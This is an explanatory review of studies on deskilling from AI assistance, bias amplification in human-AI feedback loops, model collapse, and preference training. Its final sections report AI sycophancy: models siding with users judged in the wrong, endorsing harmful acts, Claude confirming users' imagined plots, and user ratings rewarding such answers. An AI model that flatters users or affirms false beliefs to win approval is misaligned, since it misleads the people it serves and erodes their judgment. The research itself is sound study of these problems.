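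AI may also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that was given each solution in advance, so its answers were accurate. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the assistant disappeared without warning before the last three problems, which were the same for everyone. The third experiment used reading comprehension. Participants could skip any problem, and because there was no penalty for wrong answers, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

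| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants in the AI group who had copied the assistant's answers. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a pretest taken without AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

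In that second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. As with the programmers, participants chose for themselves how to use the AI.

Adults are unlikely to forget how fractions work in 15 minutes, so these results probably reflect reduced effort or lack of warm-up more than lost knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow and hard, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. Participants' pay did not depend on getting the answers right, so they had less reason to persist than a doctor treating a patient. The researchers tested people only immediately after removing the assistant, so the effect may have worn off by the next day.

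*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar experiment with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was no longer available. Their later skill depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

Few studies have followed people for longer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one by Rani and colleagues that lasted several weeks. AI help immediately improved people's accuracy, but their accuracy on new items just after using AI fell from week to week. No group worked without AI throughout, so the decline could have had another cause, such as boredom. An earlier study by Karny and colleagues found neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting gain.

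### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland. In late 2021, the centers introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

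In the three months before they got the software, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did with the software off, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while similar software was on.

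The fall in detection may also have had causes other than a loss of skill. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, almost twice as many as in the first. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on the length of the examinations. Detection fell most at the two centers where it had been highest, as it would if their first-period rates had been unusually high by chance. The doctors also knew whether the software was on.

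*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that the doctors did not find significantly fewer adenomas per colonoscopy or fewer advanced adenomas. The point about adenomas per colonoscopy is weak, because the number did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop only narrowly missed statistical significance. The point about advanced adenomas is stronger, because they matter more for patients and their number hardly changed.

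With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. That was lower than their rate before they had the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps they had become so much less attentive that the software could not make up for it. But a change in the patients could also have lowered their detection rates both with and without the software.

A comparison group of doctors at similar centers who never had the software would help to settle this, by showing how much detection would have fallen anyway. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) uses the term "skilling effect" for the effect of earlier algorithm use on people's unaided decisions, which is negative if those decisions get worse and positive if they get better. A before-and-after comparison mixes this effect with everything else that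 changes over time, including the doctors' experience, patients and workload.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterward. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Their rate afterward was 36.3%, which was not significantly higher than at the start once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors.

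The Norwegian result is compatible with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm might disappear once the software is gone. Their estimate for the experienced doctors is also uncertain enough to allow a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the fall in Poland. Their study had no comparison group either, so the experience doctors gained over the months could have hidden a loss of skill.

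### When people learn from AI

Some studies find that people do better on their own after using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI performed better in their later examinations, but the study covered only six doctors. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed by Pedersen and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline after the software arrived and that the doctors who were already good at it improved faster, although they might have improved over three years anyway.

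The guided tutor in Turkey prevented harm without producing a gain, but other educational tools have produced gains. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants, in which those who practiced mathematics with help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. Brookings summarizes four randomized trials of tutoring platforms that use generative AI and concludes that these platforms can improve learning.

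Some workers have also kept what they learned from AI when working without it. Yao reports that, in a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, call-center staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they first used it. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those in the control group, but more of them did either poorly or well. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some junior lawyers and replaced it for others.

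Yao's own study covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests and practice, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for its likely traces, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among most users, those who showed these traces more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved slightly less. A typical difference between users in these traces was associated with a shortfall of about 6% of the average gain. He found no significant loss among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one such contest, teams whose members had shifted more toward AI-style practice tended to score higher. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which he says select people who use AI to practice more effectively and keep out those who use it to avoid practice. The data fit this explanation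 but can't prove it, because strong programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt.

People can learn strategies from AI that they would almost never find themselves, and then pass them on to others. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) had 1,155 people play a game in which they moved through a network to collect points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. Only one of the 600 people in 15 all-human groups discovered it. Another 15 groups each had three software players, in the first generation only, that had found the strategy through extensive training. Each new generation of players could watch and copy someone from the previous one. In nine of these groups, people were still using the strategy four generations later.

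Many of these players could explain the strategy in their own words, so they had learned more than a sequence of moves. But the game made good advice easy to recognize by showing players the average scores of the people and software they could learn from, and 87% chose the one with the highest score. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery will last among people only if it is hard for them to find alone, easy enough to learn and visibly better. Doctors who never learn what their patients really had would struggle to tell whether a model's unfamiliar advice was better or worse.

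### When fading skill matters for training data

People who follow a model more accurate than they are make better decisions, even while their own skill fades. Suppose a doctor would correctly diagnose 80 of 100 patients on her own, and a model gets 90 right. If she always follows the model, ten more patients get the right diagnosis, and the next model trains on labels that are 90% correct instead of 80%. But if the next model imitates those labels, it can't learn anything the first model hadn't already learned.

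To improve on the first model, the next one needs examples that the first model got wrong and the doctor got right. Suppose she would recognize the correct diagnosis for six of the ten patients the model misdiagnosed. If she overrules it for those six and follows it otherwise, 96% of the labels are correct. If her skill fades until she recognizes only two of the six, 92% are correct. She still does far better with the model than she ever did alone, but two-thirds of her corrections are missing from the training data. The clinic would be unlikely to notice, because she now agrees with the model more often.

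In experiments that Yao describes, Fügener and colleagues found that advice from AI made each person more accurate, but it also made people's answers more alike and caused people to lose some of the knowledge they had that the AI lacked. As a result, groups who worked with AI were far less effective than groups who worked without it.

Fading skill matters less for training data if laboratory results or later outcomes correct the labels. It matters more if the clinic relies on doctors to notice when the model is wrong, for example because a new disease has appeared since it was trained. Doctors might also learn a model's particular mistakes, which would then appear even in the labels they produce without it.

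None of the skill studies described here trained a later model on participants' decisions, so they do not measure how much worse the training data would become. Most tested whether people could produce a right answer alone. Correcting a model requires noticing that its answer is wrong, which may be easier or harder. The programming quiz came closest to testing this because it required people to find errors in code, and AI users fell furthest behind on those questions.

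Most of the studies lasted between a few minutes and a few months, while a clinic might retrain its model for many years. By then, some of its doctors will never have practiced without one. Researchers may also find it increasingly hard to collect unaided judgments for comparison. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, which had stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

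## Do models copy human errors or enlarge them?

A model trained on people's mistakes can copy them, average them out or enlarge them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports all three outcomes in a series of studies with 1,401 participants. One of these studies reproduced more of the judgment loop than the experiments described so far, because the researchers trained a model on people's answers and then showed the model's answers to other people.

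In that study, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second at a time and judged whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended sad and happy photographs in known proportions, so they knew the right answers, and exactly half of the groups were more sad. Participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a small bias that shrank with practice. The rate was 57% in the first quarter of the trials and 52% in the rest.

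The researchers then trained a neural network on all 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It classified 65% of them as "more sad", so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15.

Next, 50 new people did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did another 300 trials with the network. In each trial, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same faces and could change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. The answers they gave before seeing the network's also changed. On average, 56.3% of these were "more sad", and the share rose from 51% in the first of six blocks to 61% in the last.

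These participants had learned the network's bias, not just accepted its suggestions. This weakens a common-sense safeguard in the clinic, which is to have doctors record a diagnosis before they see the model's suggestion. The suggestion for that patient can't influence the diagnosis, but the suggestions the doctor saw for hundreds of earlier patients may.

### Why noisy answers make a bias grow

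Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network enlarged the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. To check, they compared networks trained on four sets of labels. Bias is the number of percentage points by which the share of "more sad" answers exceeds 50%.

| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | Bias of labels | Accuracy of network | Bias of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
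| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

Training adjusts the network to match as many labels as possible. If the labels are random, the faces give no clue to them, so the best strategy is to always answer "more sad", the more common label. That matches 53% of the labels, while random guessing would match only 50%. If nearly all the labels are correct, the network can predict almost all of them from the faces, and it gains nothing by favoring "more sad".

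People's answers fall between these extremes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups of faces are ordered from happiest to saddest. The share of careful observers' answers that are "more sad" rises evenly from 23% for the happiest group to 83% for the saddest. It passes 50% at the 45th group, so a network that always gives the majority answer calls 55 groups "more sad". For careless observers, the share rises only from 47% to 59%. It passes 50% at the 25th group, so the network calls 75 groups "more sad". Both sets of observers answer "more sad" 53% of the time on average, a bias of 3 points, but the network's bias is 5 points with the careful observers and 25 with the careless ones.

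The network trained on participants' answers was also slightly more accurate than the participants (66% versus 63%) because it averaged out some of their random errors. A company that measured only accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the fivefold increase in bias.

### What the comparison groups add

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether people would enlarge the bias in the same way. They replaced the network with 50 people, who watched the first group's answers and then judged new faces. This second group answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the first group. Another 50 people then worked with answers from the second group, and their own bias did not increase significantly.

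This comparison changes two things at once, since the network was more biased than the human partners and participants knew it was an AI system. The researchers therefore ran two more versions of the study in which they mislabeled the source. When participants thought the network was another person, their share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.3% in the last. When they thought human answers came from an AI system, it rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. Both increases were smaller than the one from 51% to 61% among people who knew they were working with the network. The label had an especially strong effect on whether people changed their answer when their partner disagreed. They did so about 32% of the time if they believed their partner was an AI system, whether or not it was, and 11% to 17% of the time if they believed it was a person.

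Accurate advice had the opposite effect. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. They worked in turn with an algorithm that was always right, one whose estimates were about 25 points too high, and one that made random errors of the same average size. Again, they gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points after they worked with the accurate algorithm. The biased algorithm pushed their estimates about 2 points upward, and in a follow-up group that worked only with that algorithm, estimates ended up about 5 points too high. The random errors had no significant effect, presumably because there was no pattern to learn. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large.

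In both tasks, training enlarged the bias, but people then took on only part of it. The dot algorithm was off by 25 points and its users by 2 to 5, while the face network was off by 15 points and its users by 6 on average. A bias can therefore grow over a full loop only if training adds more than people leave out.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. They asked it for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the images showed White men. Participants saw three of these images at a time for a second and a half. Before and after, they chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. The second test came right after the images, so the experiment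 doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

The researchers describe a snowball effect, but they did not train a second network on the final group's answers. That group was more biased than the first, so a second network might well have started from worse data. But the network's bias would also have depended on how consistent those answers were. Practice without the network might also have removed the group's bias.

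Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that biases compound from one generation of language models to the next. They cite hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues, in which people copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased system almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. They also cite studies that found stronger hidden biases in newer models than in older ones. But newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and training method, so a rise in bias doesn't show that feedback caused it. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers have to repeat the training step while holding everything else fixed.

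### Keeping the original data

The first well-known experiments of this kind, from 2023 and 2024, were on model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles and had it write a new data set of the same size. They trained the next generation of the model on that data set, then repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting real text. The generation trained on real articles scored 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw no real articles, but only slightly when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles each time.

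In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep all the earlier training data. They trained language models on short children's stories and had each generation write an equal number of new ones. The error on real stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The size of the data set did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories also got worse, though more slowly.

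A simple linear model shows why keeping the old data helps. Each round of training adds some random error. If each new batch replaces the old data, these errors add up, so after 20 rounds the total is about 20 times the first error. If the new batches are added to the old data, each is a smaller part of the whole, and the error added in round i is 1/i² of the first. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first error, which never exceeds 1.65 times, however many rounds follow.

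Gerstgrasser and colleagues found one partial exception. When they trained models on photographs of faces and kept all the data, the error still rose slowly. The generated faces continued to vary in major ways, such as gender, but no longer had details like glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse prevented if the error stays within a limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter test, comparing the error with what it would have been with the same amount of real data. In the linear model, ten rounds of fresh real data would cut the error to about a tenth of its starting level. Ten rounds of accumulated synthetic data leave it at about one and a half times that level, which counts as collapse under the stricter test.

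Later theory has made the conditions for collapse more precise. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that when data accumulates, a common method of fitting models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero. The proof relies on standard assumptions about the model, and the paper also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that training stays within a bounded distance of a stable state if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. According to the summary of earlier work in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the factors that matter are the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the growth of the data set.

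Checking the synthetic data can also help. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on a verified subset did much better than models trained on unverified output, and sometimes better than models trained on the full human-written data set. For the clinic, the equivalent would be to keep only the diagnoses that a laboratory result confirms.

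"Real data" in these experiments means data that no model has influenced. In the clinic, only diagnoses made before the doctors began using the model qualify, and those contain the doctors' mistakes. Keeping them in the training data would limit how far later models can drift from the doctors' judgment, but it would not bring the models any closer to the ground truth.

### A limit on how far bias can grow

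Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how much fresh human data it takes to hold a bias in check. In their model, the data set grows in every round by m labels from people and k labels from the latest model. They assume that a newly trained model is never more than some amount d more biased than the data it trained on. Its bias, measured against the human labels, then never exceeds

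d × (m + k)/m.

To derive the limit, suppose the data have drifted from the human labels by B. A model that trains on them is off by at most B + d. The model supplies a share k/(m + k) of the next batch, so that batch is off by at most (B + d) × k/(m + k). The data stop drifting when this bound equals B. Solving for B gives dk/m, and adding d for the model gives the formula.

The limit is 2d if people supply half of the new labels and 5d if they supply a fifth. If no new labels come from people free of the model's influence, m is zero and the formula sets no limit. A clinic where every doctor consults the model would be in this position, unless the doctors still contribute some judgment of their own, as in Hardt's account of stable signals.

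The rest depends on d, the bias that a single round of training adds. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women in hospital uniforms. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A model that gives its best guess labels every woman a nurse, which raises the share of nurses from 67% to 100%. This model behaves like the face network with random labels. A model that samples, choosing "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time, makes more mistakes about individual women but keeps the share at 67%.

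When Taori and Hashimoto ran the process on real models, the size of the first step was a good predictor of later changes. In one test, half the pictures showed dogs, and the model usually identified pictures correctly. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labeled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Its accuracy improved in both cases because the data set grew.

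A second test used pictures of activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were women according to the human labels. The first model, before any feedback, labeled 90% of them as women. After 16 rounds of feedback, the share was 97% when models made most of the labels and 95% when they made half. Most of the increase therefore came from the first model. The later rounds added 5 to 7 points, but could have added at most 10. In activities where most people were men, the models increasingly labeled people as men.

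In the third test, a language model completed sentences, and the researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. With sampling, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per text over 13 rounds. With beam search, a method that looks for the most likely wording, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the predicted limit. The researchers had estimated d from the first model alone, and d may not stay that small with beam search. Shumailov and colleagues also generated their text with beam search, so some of the decline they saw may have come from that choice.

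Taori and Hashimoto stabilized beam search by training the model five times as long, until it had nearly memorized its data. The final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the model became far worse at predicting new text, with a perplexity of 599 instead of 32.

### Repeated training of language models

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a personality trait grows when language models train on one another's output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They trained a model on examples of one of seven traits, including flattery, cynicism about humanity and a superstitious belief in luck. The model then wrote new material, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of the original model, and they repeated this for several cycles. Another language model scored how strongly each generation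 showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

Most traits stayed level or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. When they answered users' questions, amplification was similarly rare and depended on small details. For example, the belief in luck grew when the researchers started from 24 examples but nearly vanished by the sixth cycle when they started from 26. The researchers also reran some cases that had shown growth, changing only the random numbers used in training and sampling. The belief in luck grew in none of ten reruns, and flattery grew in five of ten. When they also retrained the first model, no trait grew again. With more data per cycle, traits neither grew nor faded much, and one persisted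 for 20 cycles.

When a trait did grow, the model's text usually got worse. In one case, the model scored near the maximum for belief in luck, but its answers had become rows of lucky emojis. A company would notice the decline long before the trait became extreme.

These results fit Taori and Hashimoto's theory. Roe and colleagues sampled their models' output, whereas the face network always gave its best guess. Sampling tends to preserve the proportions in the training data. The training data also differed between the two experiments. Glickman and Sharot's network was trained on inconsistent human answers, while each of these language models was trained to imitate the text of a similar model.

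Preference training was the exception. In each pair of answers, the preferred one came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, as if users always liked the newest version best. When each cycle continued from the latest model, the belief in luck and a gushing, mystical tone grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

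A model trained to imitate its predecessor has a fixed target. If the predecessor scores 60 for a trait, a perfect copy also scores 60, and an imperfect one usually scores less. Preference training instead makes the model more like the latest version and less like the original, which can push it past 60, and the next cycle then starts from that higher score. Text quality also deteriorated less than under imitation, although sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues consider continual preference training the most worrying case because a model can become more biased and still seem to work.

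No people took part in the study, so the constant preference for the newest answer is an assumption. Real users might tire of an extreme trait, or their taste might shift toward what the model already does. The experiments were also small, with limited data, 12 test questions per trait and models from only two families. But they show that how a model is retrained can matter more than how many rounds of retraining it goes through.

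Even without any training, information can be lost when AI models repeatedly relay a text, though the losses can level off. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a short news article through a chain of 100 AI agents, each of which relayed the important parts to the next. About nine of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted longest, while quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly. Across their studies, people remembered fewer facts from the relayed texts than from the originals but found the relayed texts more polished and credible, so readers have little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

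### What happens when a whole society shares one model

All these experiments follow a single chain of models. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a population whose members learn from each other and from an AI system that trains on their opinions. Each person starts with a noisy but unbiased estimate of an unknown number, so the best possible estimate is the plain average of everyone's starting estimates.

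People don't have access to that average. In each period, they replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, as in a standard model of social learning named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. The AI aggregator computes its own weighted average of everyone's current opinions and uses it to update its output:

new output = (1 − u) × old output + u × average of current opinions.

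Here u is the speed of updating. The aggregator's training weights determine how much each group's opinions count in its average. Each person then combines what they hear from others with the AI's output:

new opinion = (1 − v) × opinions heard from others + v × AI output.

People can differ in how much they rely on AI, v. Everyone eventually agrees, and Acemoglu and colleagues define the learning gap as the distance between this consensus and the plain average of the first estimates.

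A gap can arise without AI if people talk mostly to their own group. Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, and two people in the same group are ten times as likely to be connected as two people in different groups. Majority members then give about 5% of their attention to the minority, while minority members give about 17% of theirs to the majority. As a result, the majority's first estimates have 78% of the influence on the consensus, compared with 67% in a plain average.

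An aggregator may not help even if its training weight on the majority is 67%. The table below applies the formula of Acemoglu and colleagues to this invented population and shows the majority's share of influence, which should be 67% and is 78% without AI. The fast aggregator replaces 90% of its output each period, and the slow one replaces 1%.

| Reliance on the AI | Fast updating | Slow updating |
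|---|---|---|
| Both groups 50% | 69% | 67% |
| Majority 5%, minority 90% | 85% | 68% |
| Majority 90%, minority 5% | 53% | 66% |

The slow aggregator helps in all three cases. The fast one helps if both groups rely on it equally but does harm in the other two cases. If mainly the minority uses it, minority members keep taking in the majority's current opinions through the AI and lose their own information. If mainly the majority uses it, the minority's opinions reach the majority repeatedly, and the minority ends up with too much influence.

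With fast updating, no single training weight for the majority lets the aggregator improve on conversation alone in both the second and third rows. The weight must be between 18% and 46% in the second row and between 70% and 90% in the third. With slow updating, any weight from 56% to 76% works for both.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a given ratio of group sizes and a wide enough range of segregation, there is a threshold speed above which no range of training weights improves learning for every level of segregation and every pattern of reliance. Below that speed, such a range exists.

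Slow updating helps because it keeps the aggregator's output close to its first output, an average of what people thought before they had influenced one another. A fast aggregator soon replaces that average with opinions already shaped by conversation and its own earlier output. Slow updating thus has much the same effect as keeping the original data in the experiments on model collapse.

But the model leaves out the main reason to update quickly, which is that circumstances change. In the model, people receive all their information at the start and the number they are estimating stays fixed, so a slow aggregator can't become outdated. In practice, a clinic that rarely retrained its model might miss a new disease. The theorem's standard is also demanding, because the same weights must work for every pattern of reliance. A developer who knew how different groups used the system could sometimes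 choose weights that help even with fast updating.

Giving more weight to the minority is also an unreliable correction. If both groups rely on the AI equally and only a little, favoring the minority improves learning at moderate levels of segregation. At low levels it overcorrects, and at high levels the groups have too little contact to correct the AI's bias. Strongly favoring the majority always makes learning worse, and the gap then grows with segregation.

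Acemoglu and colleagues get better results from local aggregators, each of which covers one topic and trains only on the group with first-hand knowledge of it. Suppose that only the minority in the same population has information about some topic, and that majority members start with an estimate of zero. Conversation alone brings everyone's estimate to 22% of the right value. If the majority relies on an aggregator for 20% of its opinion and the minority for 50%, a fast global aggregator with the earlier training weights raises this to only 23%, while an equally fast local one raises it to 75%.

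In the model, local aggregators improve learning about every topic, and replacing them with a single global one worsens learning about at least one. A global aggregator uses the same training weights for every topic, so it can't give more weight to the majority on topics the majority knows about and to the minority on the others. Local aggregators still feed opinions back to the people they came from, but they don't mix in the views of people who never had any information.

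This advantage depends on assumptions that favor local systems. Their designers must know which group is informed, and that group must rely on its own aggregator more than outsiders do. A clinic could try something similar by training a model for skin diseases only on dermatologists' diagnoses.

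## What happens when chat assistants are trained on their users' approval?

Chat assistants learn partly from people's approval, because many requests, such as for help replying to an angry friend, have no single right answer. If using an assistant makes people less careful about what they approve, the next version learns from those less careful approvals.

### How preference training works

Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text, and they train it on examples of good answers. Preference training comes next. In a common version, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices and trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

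chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first, and if the first leads by 1.39 points, it predicts an 80% chance. The assistant then answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People judged only the original pairs, so at this stage the assistant learns from predicted approval.

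Careless ratings enter through those pairs. Suppose one answer is correct but clumsy, and the other is wrong but reads well. Careful raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time, while tired raters, who only skim, choose it 30% of the time. If all the raters are careful, the correct answer leads by 1.39 points. If half of them are tired, raters choose it 55% of the time and its lead shrinks to 0.2 points. If 70% are tired, raters choose it only 45% of the time, and the wrong answer leads by 0.2 points.

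Training can turn this small lead into a strong habit. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the weaker the penalty, the more a small difference in score changes the model's answers. In the standard formula, full training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e^(lead/penalty). If the assistant starts out giving each answer half the time, the lead is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.1, it ends up giving the wrong answer 88% of the time. Raters preferred that answer only 55% of the time, and a model that imitated their choices would give it just as often as they chose it.

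Roe and colleagues note that almost all modern language models go through some form of preference training. In this training, earlier models often write the candidate answers, or rank them in place of people.

### Why people reward flattery

Even alert raters can reward a model for being sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users or flatters them too much. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of preference training, suggests that sycophancy may be helpfulness taken to an extreme, because an assistant that assumes the user is right appears more helpful. It cites work by Wei and colleagues in which models became much worse at simple arithmetic after a user stated that 1 + 1 = 956446.

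Flattery about personal matters is harder to spot than a wrong sum. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged that the writer was. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one example, in which someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash with them. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

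The models also responded to 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. When they took a side, they endorsed the act 47% of the time. But the typical model took a side on only 1,432 statements, so it endorsed the act in roughly a tenth of all 6,560.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts from the forum, then read an AI answer that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or critical. The table shows the effect of flattery compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

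| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict | Rated quality of answer | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, "AI" or "human" author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

All these effects are statistically significant. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Participants also trusted the flattering AI more. They thought less of an answer when told it came from an AI system, but the answer influenced their judgment just as much.

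The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize, rather than flattery making them less willing. In the third experiment, nobody else judged who was at fault, so some participants who felt they were in the right may have been correct. The researchers also measured people's intentions after a single exchange, and those may not predict what people do later.

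A reward model that accurately predicted these ratings would give flattering answers higher scores, even though those answers made people less willing to admit a fault. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings.

### Harm that users notice and harm they don't

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in everyday use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations by whether each could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over a personal decision. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some of these, users described elaborate plots against them and Claude told them the plots were real.

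The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

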